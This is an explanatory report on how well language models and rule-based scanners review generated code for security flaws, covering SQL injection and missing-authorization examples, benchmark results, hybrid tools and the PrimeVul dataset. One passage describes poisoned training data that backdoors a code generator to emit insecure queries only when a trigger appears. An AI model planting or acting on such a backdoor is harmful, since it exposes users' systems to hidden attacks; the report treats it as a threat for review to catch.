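# How accurately language models review generated code for security flaws

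## What a security reviewer of generated code has to decide

Security code review means examining a program's source code for flaws that an attacker could use. For decades people did this by reading the code, with help from rule-based scanners, which report code that matches hand-written rules. Language models now both write code and review it. In this report, a generator is a language model that writes or completes code. A reviewer is a language model, used alone or as part of a larger system, that is asked whether a piece of code contains a security flaw.

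Much new code now comes from agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, for example to open files, edit them and run tests. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. It also cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work. Developers check a shrinking share of the code that agents write, which is the main reason to have models check it.

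### How a generator completes code

A generator works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a bracket. It takes everything in front of it (a comment, a half-written function, other files from the project) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. For a context *c* and a completion of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, the probability of the whole completion is the product

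P(*x*₁ | *c*) · P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) · … · P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing code, which makes it likely to produce code similar to what followed similar contexts in training. They usually train it further to produce answers that people like or that pass tests. Neither stage distinguishes secure code from insecure code unless someone adds security to the training signal. The model's output is also usually partly random, so the same request can produce a secure function on one run and an insecure one on the next.

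### Two vulnerable functions

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not permit, such as reveal another person's records. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A function that rounds prices wrongly will annoy customers, but it doesn't let an outsider do anything they couldn't do before.

Here is a function that looks up a customer by name:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
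    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

It builds a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, by joining strings. For the name Miller it works. But the database receives a single string, in which nothing marks off the programmer's part from the visitor's part. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then some SQL can change the query itself, and perhaps read the whole table. Programmers call this SQL injection. The usual fix hands the name over separately, so that the database treats it only as a value:

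```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The second example fetches an invoice for a customer of a web shop:

```python
def get_invoice(db, invoice_id):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))
```

This query already uses the safe form. The trouble is that the function returns any invoice to anyone who asks. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the browser's address bar may see a stranger's invoice. The fix adds a condition:

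```python
def get_invoice(db, invoice_id, customer_id):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
        (invoice_id, customer_id))
```

Here `customer_id` has to come from the login session and not from the visitor's request.

Each line of the unfixed invoice function is correct, but the function doesn't compare the invoice with the logged-in customer. Whether it should depends on facts outside the function. The same code would be sound in a public register of government spending, or in the shop if the code calling it had already made the comparison. A reviewer that receives only these two lines cannot tell whether the comparison is needed. The safety of the string-joined query also depends on its surroundings (it is harmless if `name` only ever comes from a fixed list inside the program), but its form is suspicious on sight.

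The security field uses two numbering systems, both run by the American non-profit MITRE. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered record of one known vulnerability. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a missing length check in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read a server's memory. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a numbered type of weakness. SQL injection is CWE-89, and the invoice function falls under CWE-862, missing authorization.

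A fix removes the vulnerability and keeps the program's intended behaviour. Most fixes in PatchDB, a collection of security patches, are one or two lines long (Livshits, 2026, *LLMs + Security = Trouble*). So a vulnerable function may differ from a secure one by only a few words in a project of many thousands of lines.

### How a generator comes to suggest insecure code

Security flaws usually get into generated code by accident. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) attributes this to training data, because public repositories contain thousands of SQL queries built by joining strings and, especially in older projects, far fewer safe ones, and models reproduce what is frequent. The company, which sells code scanners, adds that both versions work on typical inputs, so training that rewards working code doesn't steer models towards the secure one. This explanation is plausible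 but largely untested, and it doesn't fully fit Veracode's own results, in which models avoided SQL injection in 82% of the relevant tasks.

The evidence is firmer for a second kind of accident, copying from the surrounding project. Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of existing code nearby. In 96 tasks, the agent wrote a new web application in a repository that held other, unrelated applications. When those applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure results was on average 3.4% lower than when there were no other applications. The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agent filled in a blanked-out region at the site of a known memory flaw. In those tasks, the share of secure results was on average 35.4% lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when that code was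 secure.

Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to explain their choices in the vulnerable code, and in 76.5% of cases the agents pointed to some other place in the code. When asked to review the same code, they identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. A model can evidently recognise on review a flaw that it wrote itself, which is a fair argument for adding a review step. But every piece of code in that test was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would have objected to sound code.

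In the other route, someone deliberately plants training examples, called poisoned data, to teach the model a behaviour they want. A generator trained on such examples can write secure code nearly all the time and insecure code when its input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. In the customer search, it would write the safe query for almost everyone and the string-joined query for the planter's chosen targets. Tests that don't contain the trigger would not reveal the insecure code.

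Poisoning of this kind is also hard to detect because the code used to train a generator has no labels to check. In a spam filter's training data, each message is labeled "spam" or "not spam", so a defender can search for labels that look wrong. The planted examples in a generator's training data are working code, and so is the output, which looks like an innocent mistake that many programmers have made. Inspecting the generated code is therefore one of the few checks left. The inspector does not need to find the trigger, because a string-joined query is equally vulnerable whether it comes from a common habit or a deliberate attack.

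### How often generated code is insecure

Since July 2025, Veracode has published the best-known series of figures. In the 29 October 2026 edition, Veracode (2026) reported that models produced code without a detected flaw in 62% of tasks on average. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73%, up from the previous record of 68%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), which tested models without the tools and checks of an agent, reported an average of 56% in July.

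In the spring edition, Veracode set 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of weakness. Each task asked the model to complete a function from a comment describing what it should do. The function could be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt did not mention security. Veracode then ran its own scanner on the result, so a flaw the scanner missed counts as a pass, and a false alarm counts as a flaw.

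Pass rates vary widely by type of weakness. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, gives the October rates for the 18 models: 87.4% for weak cryptography, 83.7% for SQL injection, 18% for cross-site scripting (untrusted text that becomes active content in a web page) and 12.6% for log injection (untrusted text written unfiltered to a log file). Only the rate for cross-site scripting had changed noticeably since July, by three points.

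Vonk also found that the category scores do not match the overall figures. The four categories average 50.4%, well short of 62%, and a three-point gain in one of four equally weighted categories cannot raise the total by six points. The July edition covered 11 models, so part of the gain may come from newer models joining the list. The spring edition has a similar gap, with categories averaging 49% against a headline of about 55%, even though each category had the same number of tasks. The contrast between types of weakness looks solid, but the six-point improvement is less certain.

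Veracode's test could not include the invoice function, because missing authorization is not among its four types of flaw. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, covered more types and used attacks instead of a scanner. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each, and had agents rewrite it from a specification that never mentioned security. The agents rebuilt a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded. The researchers accepted a security test only if it failed on the original vulnerable code and passed on the fixed version.

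Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, depending on the model. Of the six models, Claude Fable 5 most often produced code that both worked and resisted the attack, doing so in 25.1% of tasks. Agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depend on a policy the specification doesn't state, as in the invoice problem.

The 25.1% comes from cases that Wu and colleagues deliberately chose to be difficult, with large fixes in large projects, so it does not estimate the share of everyday code that is secure. Attack tests can also miss flaws, since another attack might succeed where the tested one failed, although a successful attack does prove that a flaw exists. At the other end of the range, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 files in public GitHub repositories that were attributed to AI tools. Python had the highest rate of flaws, with at least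 one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. In between, *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark drawn from real repositories.

These figures do not contradict one another, because they count different things by different methods. In all of them, there are plenty of flaws for a reviewer to find. None of them gives the share of functions that are vulnerable in everyday work, because the three tests used only tasks where a flaw was possible and the GitHub analysis counted whole files, not functions.

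### Counting a reviewer's errors

A reviewer can flag a piece of code, calling it vulnerable, or clear it. Suppose it reads 1,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vulnerable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all code under review that is vulnerable, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of vulnerable code that the reviewer flags, 80 in 100, or 80%; the remaining 20% is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of sound code that the reviewer flags, 90 in 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged code that is vulnerable, 80 in 170, or 47%. The flag rate is the share of all code that the reviewer flags, correctly or not, 170 in 1,000, or 17%.

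If 100 of 1,000 functions are flawed, a reviewer that catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions raises 90 false alarms and only 80 true ones. Its precision would be even lower if flaws were rarer. This problem isn't visible from accuracy alone, since the reviewer judges 890 of the functions correctly, while a program that approved every function unread would judge 900 correctly.

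A function that the reviewer clears may still be vulnerable. Of the 830 cleared functions, 20 are vulnerable, about 2.4%, down from 10% before the review. Livshits argues that these missed flaws matter more than their number suggests, because the most damaging flaws often appear only after a rare chain of conditions, and when any automated search finds nothing there, it is often because the search never reached those conditions.

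A reviewer's usefulness therefore depends on whether it detects flaws, whether it leaves sound code alone, and whether its errors are independent of the generator's. Independence matters because a miss rate measured on other people's code applies to the generator's code only if the generator's flaws are no harder for the reviewer to detect. In the example, 20 vulnerable functions in 1,000 get through. If both models learned the same insecure patterns from the same public code, or were exposed to the same planted examples, the reviewer could miss the very flaws that the generator writes. In the worst case, all 100 vulnerable functions would get through.

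## What rule-based scanners catch and what they miss

Rule-based scanners are the main alternative to a model reviewer. Because their rules are hand-written, they do not learn insecure practices from the public code the generator was trained on, but they find only the flaws that a rule describes. Most scanners work by matching patterns in the code and following data through the program.

### Matching a pattern

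A scanner first parses the code into a tree in which each assignment, call and operator is a node. A rule describes a pattern in that tree. A rule for SQL injection might match a variable that is assigned a string joined to something other than a fixed string, followed by a call to `execute` with that variable as its first argument. The unfixed customer search matches this pattern, so the scanner flags it, whatever the variables are named. The corrected version passes because the first argument of `execute` is now a fixed string.

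This rule takes no account of where `name` comes from, so it also flags the harmless case of a fixed list.

### Following data to a dangerous operation

Data-flow analysis deals with that problem by using three lists. Sources are places where untrusted data enters the program, dangerous operations (also called sinks) are places where such data can do harm, and cleaning steps make the data safe. Suppose the web shop calls the customer search like this:

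```python
def search_page(request, db):
    return find_customer(db, request.args["name"])
```

The scanner then follows the visitor's text:

1. `request.args` is on the list of sources, so the scanner marks the value as untrusted.
2. The marked value enters `find_customer` as `name`.
3. The program joins `name` into a longer string, so `query` becomes marked too.
4. `query` arrives as the first argument of `execute`, which is on the list of dangerous operations, and the scanner reports the path.

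In the fixed version, the marked value arrives as the second argument of `execute`, which is not on the list, so the scanner reports nothing. The scanner also removes the mark when a value passes through a cleaning step. For example, if the page asked for a customer number and passed it through `int()`, the mark would be removed because the result could only be a number.

Scanners differ in how far they trace a value through a program. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compares three widely used ones. CodeQL stores the program as a database and runs queries over it. Meta's Infer summarizes each function and combines the summaries. Semgrep mainly matches patterns and, in the version tested, traces data only within a single file.

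Neither technique catches the flaw in the invoice function. The visitor's `invoice_id` is marked, but the function passes it as the second argument of `execute`, which is safe, and the query is a fixed string. The fixed version differs only by a condition inside the SQL text, and no general rule requires that condition. A developer could write a rule for this shop, such as "every query on the `invoices` table must mention `customer_id`", but it would raise false alarms wherever the calling code had already checked that the invoice belonged to the customer. Someone would also first have to realise that the table needs protection, which is most of what it takes to find the flaw.

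### Why a scanner misses a flaw

Scanners miss some flaws because they have no rule for them. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 security scanners and found that most cover a limited set of weaknesses. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) shows the effect in a test of six C scanners. The tools had the least support for two classes of flaw, faulty control flow and unchecked input. Together, they found and correctly classified only two of the 19 vulnerabilities in those classes.

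In other cases a rule exists but doesn't cover the library the program uses. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checked web certificates insecurely. CodeQL had rules for this kind of mistake, but some of them covered OpenSSL functions, and the program used the Windows equivalents.

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested CodeQL on 50 known memory leaks in C and C++ projects. With its standard rules, CodeQL found 3. When the researchers supplied the names of each project's own functions for allocating and releasing memory, it found 28.

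A flaw may also be a missing step. Scanners can detect it if a rule states when the step is due, for example that a function must release memory before it returns. Such rules easily raise false alarms, because the step may happen elsewhere or be unnecessary. In the multimedia project GPAC, CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers (references that point to nothing). Li and colleagues traced 4,827 of them to functions that, by the project's conventions, never return a null pointer, so the code did not need to check for one.

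Finally, the flaw may depend on what the program is meant to do, as with the invoice function. A general-purpose rule cannot distinguish a shop's private records from a public register. A language model might do better here because names and comments often hint at a program's purpose. It can guess from `invoice` and `customer_id` that invoices are private.

A scanner may also miss flaws because it did not analyze the code properly. In tests by Tang and colleagues, 79% of Semgrep's runs had a parsing problem or a timeout, although every run reported success.

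### Recall on real vulnerabilities

Lipp and colleagues ran six scanners on 27 C and C++ programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The best scanner, a commercial one, missed 47% of them, even though any warning in one affected function counted as a detection. It missed 80% when it had to flag every affected function and name the right class of flaw. The best combination of scanners lowered those miss rates to 30% and 69%, but flagged another 15% of all functions. Earlier tests with artificial bugs often reported detection rates around 80%, so those bugs were evidently easier to find than real ones.

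Charoenwet and colleagues ran a test closer to code review, using five scanners on 815 code changes that had contributed to 319 real vulnerabilities. The most productive scanner was Flawfinder, which mainly looks for calls to C functions known to be risky. It gave a warning in at least one vulnerable function for 52% of the changes. The five scanners together did so for 78%.

On manual inspection, at least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were irrelevant to the vulnerability. CodeQL's detection rate fell from 46% to 11% when a warning counted only if it matched the broad type of flaw.

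The largest and newest test makes the same problem plainer. Tang and colleagues collected 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2025, half of them vulnerable and half fixed. They counted any security warning in the files that the fix had touched:

| Scanner | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
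| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Apart from the 2024 release of Infer, the scanners flagged fixed code about as often as vulnerable code. CodeQL's recall and false alarm rate both nearly tripled in five years. Some of the false alarms may point to other real flaws in the same files, but many of the hits are probably also unrelated to the known vulnerability. Recall is therefore best read as an upper limit when any nearby warning counts as a hit.

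### Models and scanners on the same code

*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models with rule-based scanners on 534 files from four open-source projects. A human reviewer had pointed out a security defect in each file. The models clearly outperformed the scanners. DeepSeek-R1, which was added to the study later, did best, followed by GPT-4. Many of the defects involved no dangerous call that a rule could match. For example, 65.1% of those in the Python files were race conditions, in which two operations interfere because of their timing. Every file contained a defect, so the study did not measure how often the models flag sound files.

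Li and colleagues ran a broader test on whole projects, using 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types. They compared scanners with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), both without internet access. A tool had to report the vulnerable spot itself. In each cell below, the first number is how many known flaws the tool found and the second is how many warnings it gave:

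| Type of flaw | Known flaws | CodeQL | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory leak (C/C++) | 50 | 3 / 21 | 34 / 81 | 40 / 100 |
| Use of freed memory (C/C++) | 25 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 22 | 9 / 51 |
| Null pointer (C/C++) | 35 | 12 / 1,110 | 22 / 60 | 16 / 93 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (Java) | 49 | 16 / 199 | 37 / 63 | 44 / 118 |
| Command injection (Java) | 11 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 5 | 5 / 12 |
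| Cross-site scripting (Java) | 28 | 1 / 11 | 14 / 38 | 18 / 107 |
| Code injection (Java) | 17 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 11 | 15 / 38 |
| Unclosed file or connection (Java) | 50 | 5 / 10 | 39 / 75 | 45 / 107 |
| All | 265 | 37 / 1,352 | 165 / 355 | 192 / 626 |

CodeQL's recall was 14%, against 62% for Codex and 72% for Claude Code. Precision was 3% for CodeQL, 46% for Codex and 31% for Claude Code. These precision figures are somewhat too low because any warning that did not match a known flaw counted as false. The other scanners also had low recall. SpotBugs found 23 of the 155 Java flaws, and Semgrep found 7 of the 215 flaws that its rules covered.

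The agents found most of the flaws the scanners found and many that the scanners missed. CodeQL alone found at most three notable flaws, all of which allowed access to files outside the permitted folder. However, the 265 flaws come from published collections, so the models may have seen them or their fixes in training.

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on recent versions of 24 live projects and modules, most of them newer than the models' training data. Nobody knows how many flaws these contain, so only the warnings can be judged. Codex's warnings were by far the most reliable, with 9 of 44 false, compared with 103 of 131 for Claude Code and 704 of a sample of 829 for CodeQL. But the CodeQL sample still included 125 correct warnings, more than the 35 from Codex and the 28 from Claude Code combined, although well over half of the 125 came from GPAC alone.

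A weakness of this part of the study is that Codex judged which warnings were real, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 94%. They checked up to five findings judged real and five judged false for each tool and project, which should have covered nearly all of Codex's 44 warnings. The difference between Codex and the scanners is too large for errors in these judgments to explain.

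Agents, too, miss flaws when they fail to recognise a project's own functions. In one missed memory leak, the relevant file had more than 17,000 lines. Both agents searched it for functions that allocate memory, but neither identified the project's own. When the researchers supplied the names of these functions, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. On average, Codex cost $5.38 per live project and Claude Code cost $9.67. Both agents took about 15 minutes or less on average, compared with 21 for CodeQL, while Semgrep finished in under a minute.

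The eight types in that test don't include missing ownership checks, like the one in the invoice function. Most of the evidence on those comes from Semgrep, which makes the scanner of the same name and sells products in this market. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Semgrep's researchers had the two agents search 11 large Python web applications for six types of flaw, then reviewed more than 400 findings by hand. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities with 14% precision. Codex, running o4-mini, found 21 with 18% precision.

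Claude Code was relatively good at finding missing ownership checks, and 22% of those it reported were real. Both agents did poorly on injection flaws because they often failed to follow data from one function to another. Results also varied between runs of the same prompt, which produced 3, then 6, then 11 findings on one application.

Later results from Li and colleagues don't support the resulting division of labour, in which models look for logic flaws and scanners look for data-flow flaws. With newer models, the agents also found far more data-flow flaws than the scanners did, at least in Java.

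Missing ownership checks, known in the industry as insecure direct object references (IDORs), remained difficult to detect in a follow-up, Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* The agents found 15 real cases and raised 93 false alarms. They did best when the program had no check or had it within a single function or file. They struggled when the check was spread over several files or when the web framework applied it automatically before the function ran. In the latter case, a secure function can look exactly like the unfixed invoice function.

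### Hybrids: IRIS and its successors

If a scanner's main weakness is incomplete lists, a language model could fill them in. IRIS, a system for Java programs, takes this approach. First, a model labels the functions, defined or imported by a project, that can act as sources or dangerous operations. IRIS then inserts the labels into prepared CodeQL queries, and CodeQL traces the data. Finally, the model checks each path that CodeQL reports and discards those it classifies as false. The scanner no longer depends on a hand-written list of libraries. It also still follows the data through large programs, which it does more reliably than the model.

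According to *Less Is More* (2026), IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 vulnerabilities in the CWE-Bench-Java collection, while CodeQL alone found 27, and IRIS raised fewer false alarms. The test by Li and colleagues confirms the gain in recall but not the reduction in false alarms. Of 105 Java flaws in the four types that IRIS covers, IRIS with GPT-4 found 43 and CodeQL found 17, but IRIS gave 801 warnings and CodeQL gave 211. Most of IRIS's false alarms on live projects occurred because the model had wrongly labelled a harmless function as a source or a dangerous operation.

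Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 in IRIS cut the warnings to 443, but also cut the flaws found to 33. On the same 105 flaws, Codex found 60 with 117 warnings, and Claude Code found 82 with 275. General agents have overtaken IRIS on both recall and precision. IRIS's one remaining advantage is that large files hardly affect it, whereas the flaws the agents miss tend to be in larger files.

The design also has built-in limits. *QLCoder* (2025) points out that IRIS depends on a limited set of query templates, so it cannot find a type of flaw that has no template. According to *vEcho* (2026), the model receives only the isolated path during the final check, so it would miss a safeguard elsewhere in the program. *ARQ* (2026) notes that sources and dangerous operations also describe some memory flaws poorly, because those flaws depend on when a program releases memory and which other references still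 point to it.

Several newer systems therefore have the model write the rules as well. QLCoder produces a complete CodeQL query from the public record of a known vulnerability, and *Less Is More* reports a 53.4% success rate for it on CWE-Bench-Java. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) tested model-written queries on 132 Java vulnerabilities. They outperformed CodeQL's own, both with CodeQL's standard lists and with those from IRIS. But the approach doesn't always work on new code. KNighter, which generates checkers from past fixes, found none of the 110 C and C++ flaws in the test by Li and colleagues.

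A scanner can also choose where the model should look. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) argues for this using two known flaws in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Five models each read the whole file eight times per flaw, and none of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct finding. Results were much better when the models received only the vulnerable function. In the FreeBSD case, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the flaw every time. But the testers already knew which function to supply, so the experiment does not show that a scanner would have selected it. It also included no functions without flaws, so it gives no false alarm rate.

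To find missing ownership checks, Semgrep sells a hybrid product in which language models use its scanning engine as a tool. In a 2026 comparison on 275 hand-reviewed cases, Semgrep reported a recall of 59.9% for this product, against 13.9% for Anthropic's Claude Security with the Mythos model and 11.3% for OpenAI's Codex Security. Semgrep had earlier cited a precision of 61% from one customer, against 22% for Claude Code in Semgrep's own tests, but the two figures were measured on different code. Combining the two methods could plausibly bring a large gain, given how much the agents in Li's test improved with a list of relevant functions. But the figures for the hybrid come from Semgrep, which sells it, and no independent test has yet confirmed them.

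## How PrimeVul measures a reviewer, and what it found in 2024

A test that measures both misses and false alarms needs many vulnerable functions and many sound ones, each reliably labeled. Writing thousands of realistic examples by hand would take too long, so researchers collect them from the history of open-source projects. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that the existing collections contained too many errors for models' high scores on them to be trusted. They built a new collection, PrimeVul, and proposed stricter ways of scoring.

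### How a fix becomes a label

Open-source projects store their history as a series of commits, which are sets of changes that a developer saves together, with a message explaining them. When a project fixes a vulnerability, the CVE record or the project's bug tracker often links to the commit with the fix, so anyone can look up the code before and after it.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, describe the usual way of turning such commits into a dataset:

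1. Collect links to fix commits from public lists of security issues.
2. Label the old version of every function that the commit changed as vulnerable.
3. Label the new version of each of these functions as sound.
4. Label all unchanged functions in the same files as sound.

A program can do nearly all of this. For DiverseVul, one extracted 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable functions from 7,514 commits. The BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul datasets were built in much the same way.

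The procedure assumes that a fix commit changes only vulnerable functions, which is often false. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the compression library Zstandard, which had a flaw that could make it write past the end of a memory buffer (CVE-2019-11922). The fix commit changed four functions, adding a missing size check to one and only debug logging to the other three. BigVul labels all four as vulnerable, so a reviewer that correctly flags the first and clears the other three would be scored as having one hit and three misses.

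Chen and colleagues sorted the wrong labels they found into three groups. Some functions had changes unrelated to the flaw, such as different spacing. Others changed only to fit the repair, for example because the repaired function now took another parameter. In the remaining cases, the vulnerability spanned several functions, so no single function was vulnerable by itself.

Sometimes the commit doesn't fix a vulnerability. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) found in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* that this was the most common cause of wrong labels in BigVul. The main source of these errors was the browser project Chromium, which supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions. Chromium is developed outside GitHub, and most of its vulnerability reports led to the wrong commits.

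The "sound" labels are uncertain too, because they only mean that nobody had reported a flaw in the function. Croft and colleagues mention that a dataset in one of their earlier studies had at least twice as many undiscovered vulnerabilities as known ones. A benchmark will therefore count some correct warnings as false alarms.

### How many labels are wrong

Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets. Three of the researchers read the code before and after the commit, the CVE record and the developers' discussions, and usually decided by majority vote. For BigVul and the other automatically labelled datasets, they used figures from Chen and colleagues.

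Only 25% of BigVul's vulnerable labels were correct. That figure is rough, because the percentages Chen and colleagues give for BigVul fit a sample of just 32 functions, 8 of them correctly labelled. In CodeXGLUE, also known as Devign, 24% of the vulnerable labels were correct, even though security researchers had spent about 600 hours classifying its commits by hand. Of the sampled CodeXGLUE functions, 58% had nothing to do with security, and many came from commits with messages such as "instrument memory management", which only sound relevant. SVEN's makers had checked each function by hand, and 94% of its vulnerable labels were correct, but it is small, with 803 vulnerable functions and nine types of weakness.

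Other audits of the same datasets produced different figures. The table gives the share of vulnerable labels accepted in each audit. The figures for Risse and colleagues, who read 100 functions per dataset, come from Zhang and Chen's account of their results.

| Dataset | Chen and colleagues, or Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Croft and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
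| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 54% | 40% |
| CodeXGLUE (Devign) | 24% | 47% | 80% | – |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | – | 56% |

Much of the disagreement is about what "vulnerable" should mean. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw. They also accepted doubtful cases and functions that only call a vulnerable function. Ding and colleagues accepted a function only if it was a security risk by itself. The stricter definition makes more sense for a test that shows the reviewer one function at a time.

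Zhang and Chen checked the labels by running the code instead of reading it. They had an agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, rebuild the old versions of the programs and try to make each supposedly vulnerable function fail. The agent tested all 35,849 vulnerable labels in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, at a cost of about $60,000. In BigVul, it confirmed 40% of the labels, rejected 43% and left the rest unresolved. Two human reviewers who did not know the agent's decisions checked 581 of them and agreed with at least 90% in every group. A confirmed label means that the function has a defect, but not necessarily the one in the CVE record or one that an attacker could reach.

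Models trained on such labels learn to reproduce the mistakes. Zhang and Chen rescored the existing answers of LineVul, a small model trained on BigVul to flag vulnerable functions, against corrected labels. Its precision dropped from 91% to 47%, while its recall hardly changed. Most of the drop came from sound functions that both LineVul and the original labels had wrongly marked as vulnerable. Part of it occurred because the corrected test omits the undecided functions.

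### Copied test items

A model should be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. Ding and colleagues compared the vulnerable functions in the test sets of four datasets with the full training sets, ignoring differences in spacing. They found exact copies of 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. DiverseVul had already been deduplicated, but with a method that treated copies with different spacing as different functions.

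A model can get a test function right from memory if its training data contains a close copy, though how much this inflates scores seems to vary. When Croft and colleagues removed such functions from the test data, LineVul's overall score fell by 14% on Devign but stayed the same on BigVul, so copies are unlikely to be the main reason for the high scores on BigVul.

Ding and colleagues also object to splitting the data at random, because a model can then be trained on later code and tested on earlier code. The training set may contain the repaired version of a vulnerable function in the test set, or other functions from the same commit with the same flaw repaired in the same way. Either would give the model information that a reviewer of new code doesn't have.

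Even without copies, a random split inflates scores because most projects appear in both the training and test sets. Chen and colleagues tested models on 95 projects absent from the training data. For one of their best models, the F1 score (defined below) fell from 49% on familiar projects to 9.4% on unfamiliar ones.

### Building PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues merged the fix commits of BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They left out CodeXGLUE because so many of its commits were not about security. They then removed all spacing from the changed functions, discarded any whose old and new versions were now identical, and kept only one copy of any that occurred more than once.

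To label a function vulnerable, they required it to satisfy at least one of two rules:

- **Single-function rule:** the function is the only one that the security commit changed.
- **Description rule:** the CVE's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US government, mentions the function by name. An entry that mentions only the file also suffices if the commit changed no other function in that file.

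The Zstandard commit changed four functions, so the single-function rule would not label any of them. Ding and colleagues dropped any commit in which no function satisfied either rule. The rules make the labels cleaner but exclude most flaws that need repairs in several places. PrimeVul therefore tests a reviewer more on local flaws than on flaws that arise from the interaction of several functions.

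In samples of 50 functions, the single-function rule was correct for 86% and the description rule for 92%. The samples were small, and the people judging them had designed the rules. But the later test by Zhang and Chen supports the result. They confirmed 92.2% of the 6,004 vulnerable labels in a later release of PrimeVul and rejected 1.4%, with nearly all the rest undecided.

The finished dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 sound functions from 755 projects, so 3% of the functions are vulnerable. It covers 140 types of weakness. The sound functions are the repaired versions of the vulnerable ones and the unchanged functions from the same commits.

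Ding and colleagues then sorted the functions by date, using the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning, and the newest 10% for testing. They kept all functions from the same commit in the same set. The test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 non-vulnerable functions.

PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, which must share at least 80% of their text. The paper lists 564 pairs in the test set, but later studies, such as Wang and Huang's *Security Is Relative* (2026), use 435. This is probably because of a second release in September 2024, which includes only vulnerabilities for which the team could retrieve further details, such as the CVE description, according to the project's code repository (DLVulDet, *PrimeVul*, 2024). Results on "the PrimeVul pairs" from 2024 and from later studies therefore don't always cover the same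 set.

### Scoring a reviewer

Most earlier studies reported accuracy or F1. Accuracy has the weakness described in the first section, because a program that labels every function safe scores 97.3% on PrimeVul's test.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The invented reviewer from the first section, with a precision of 47% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 59%. Ding and colleagues object that F1 doesn't show how a reviewer trades missed flaws against false alarms. When nearly all code is free of security flaws, a reviewer with a respectable F1 can still raise more false alarms than developers will read.

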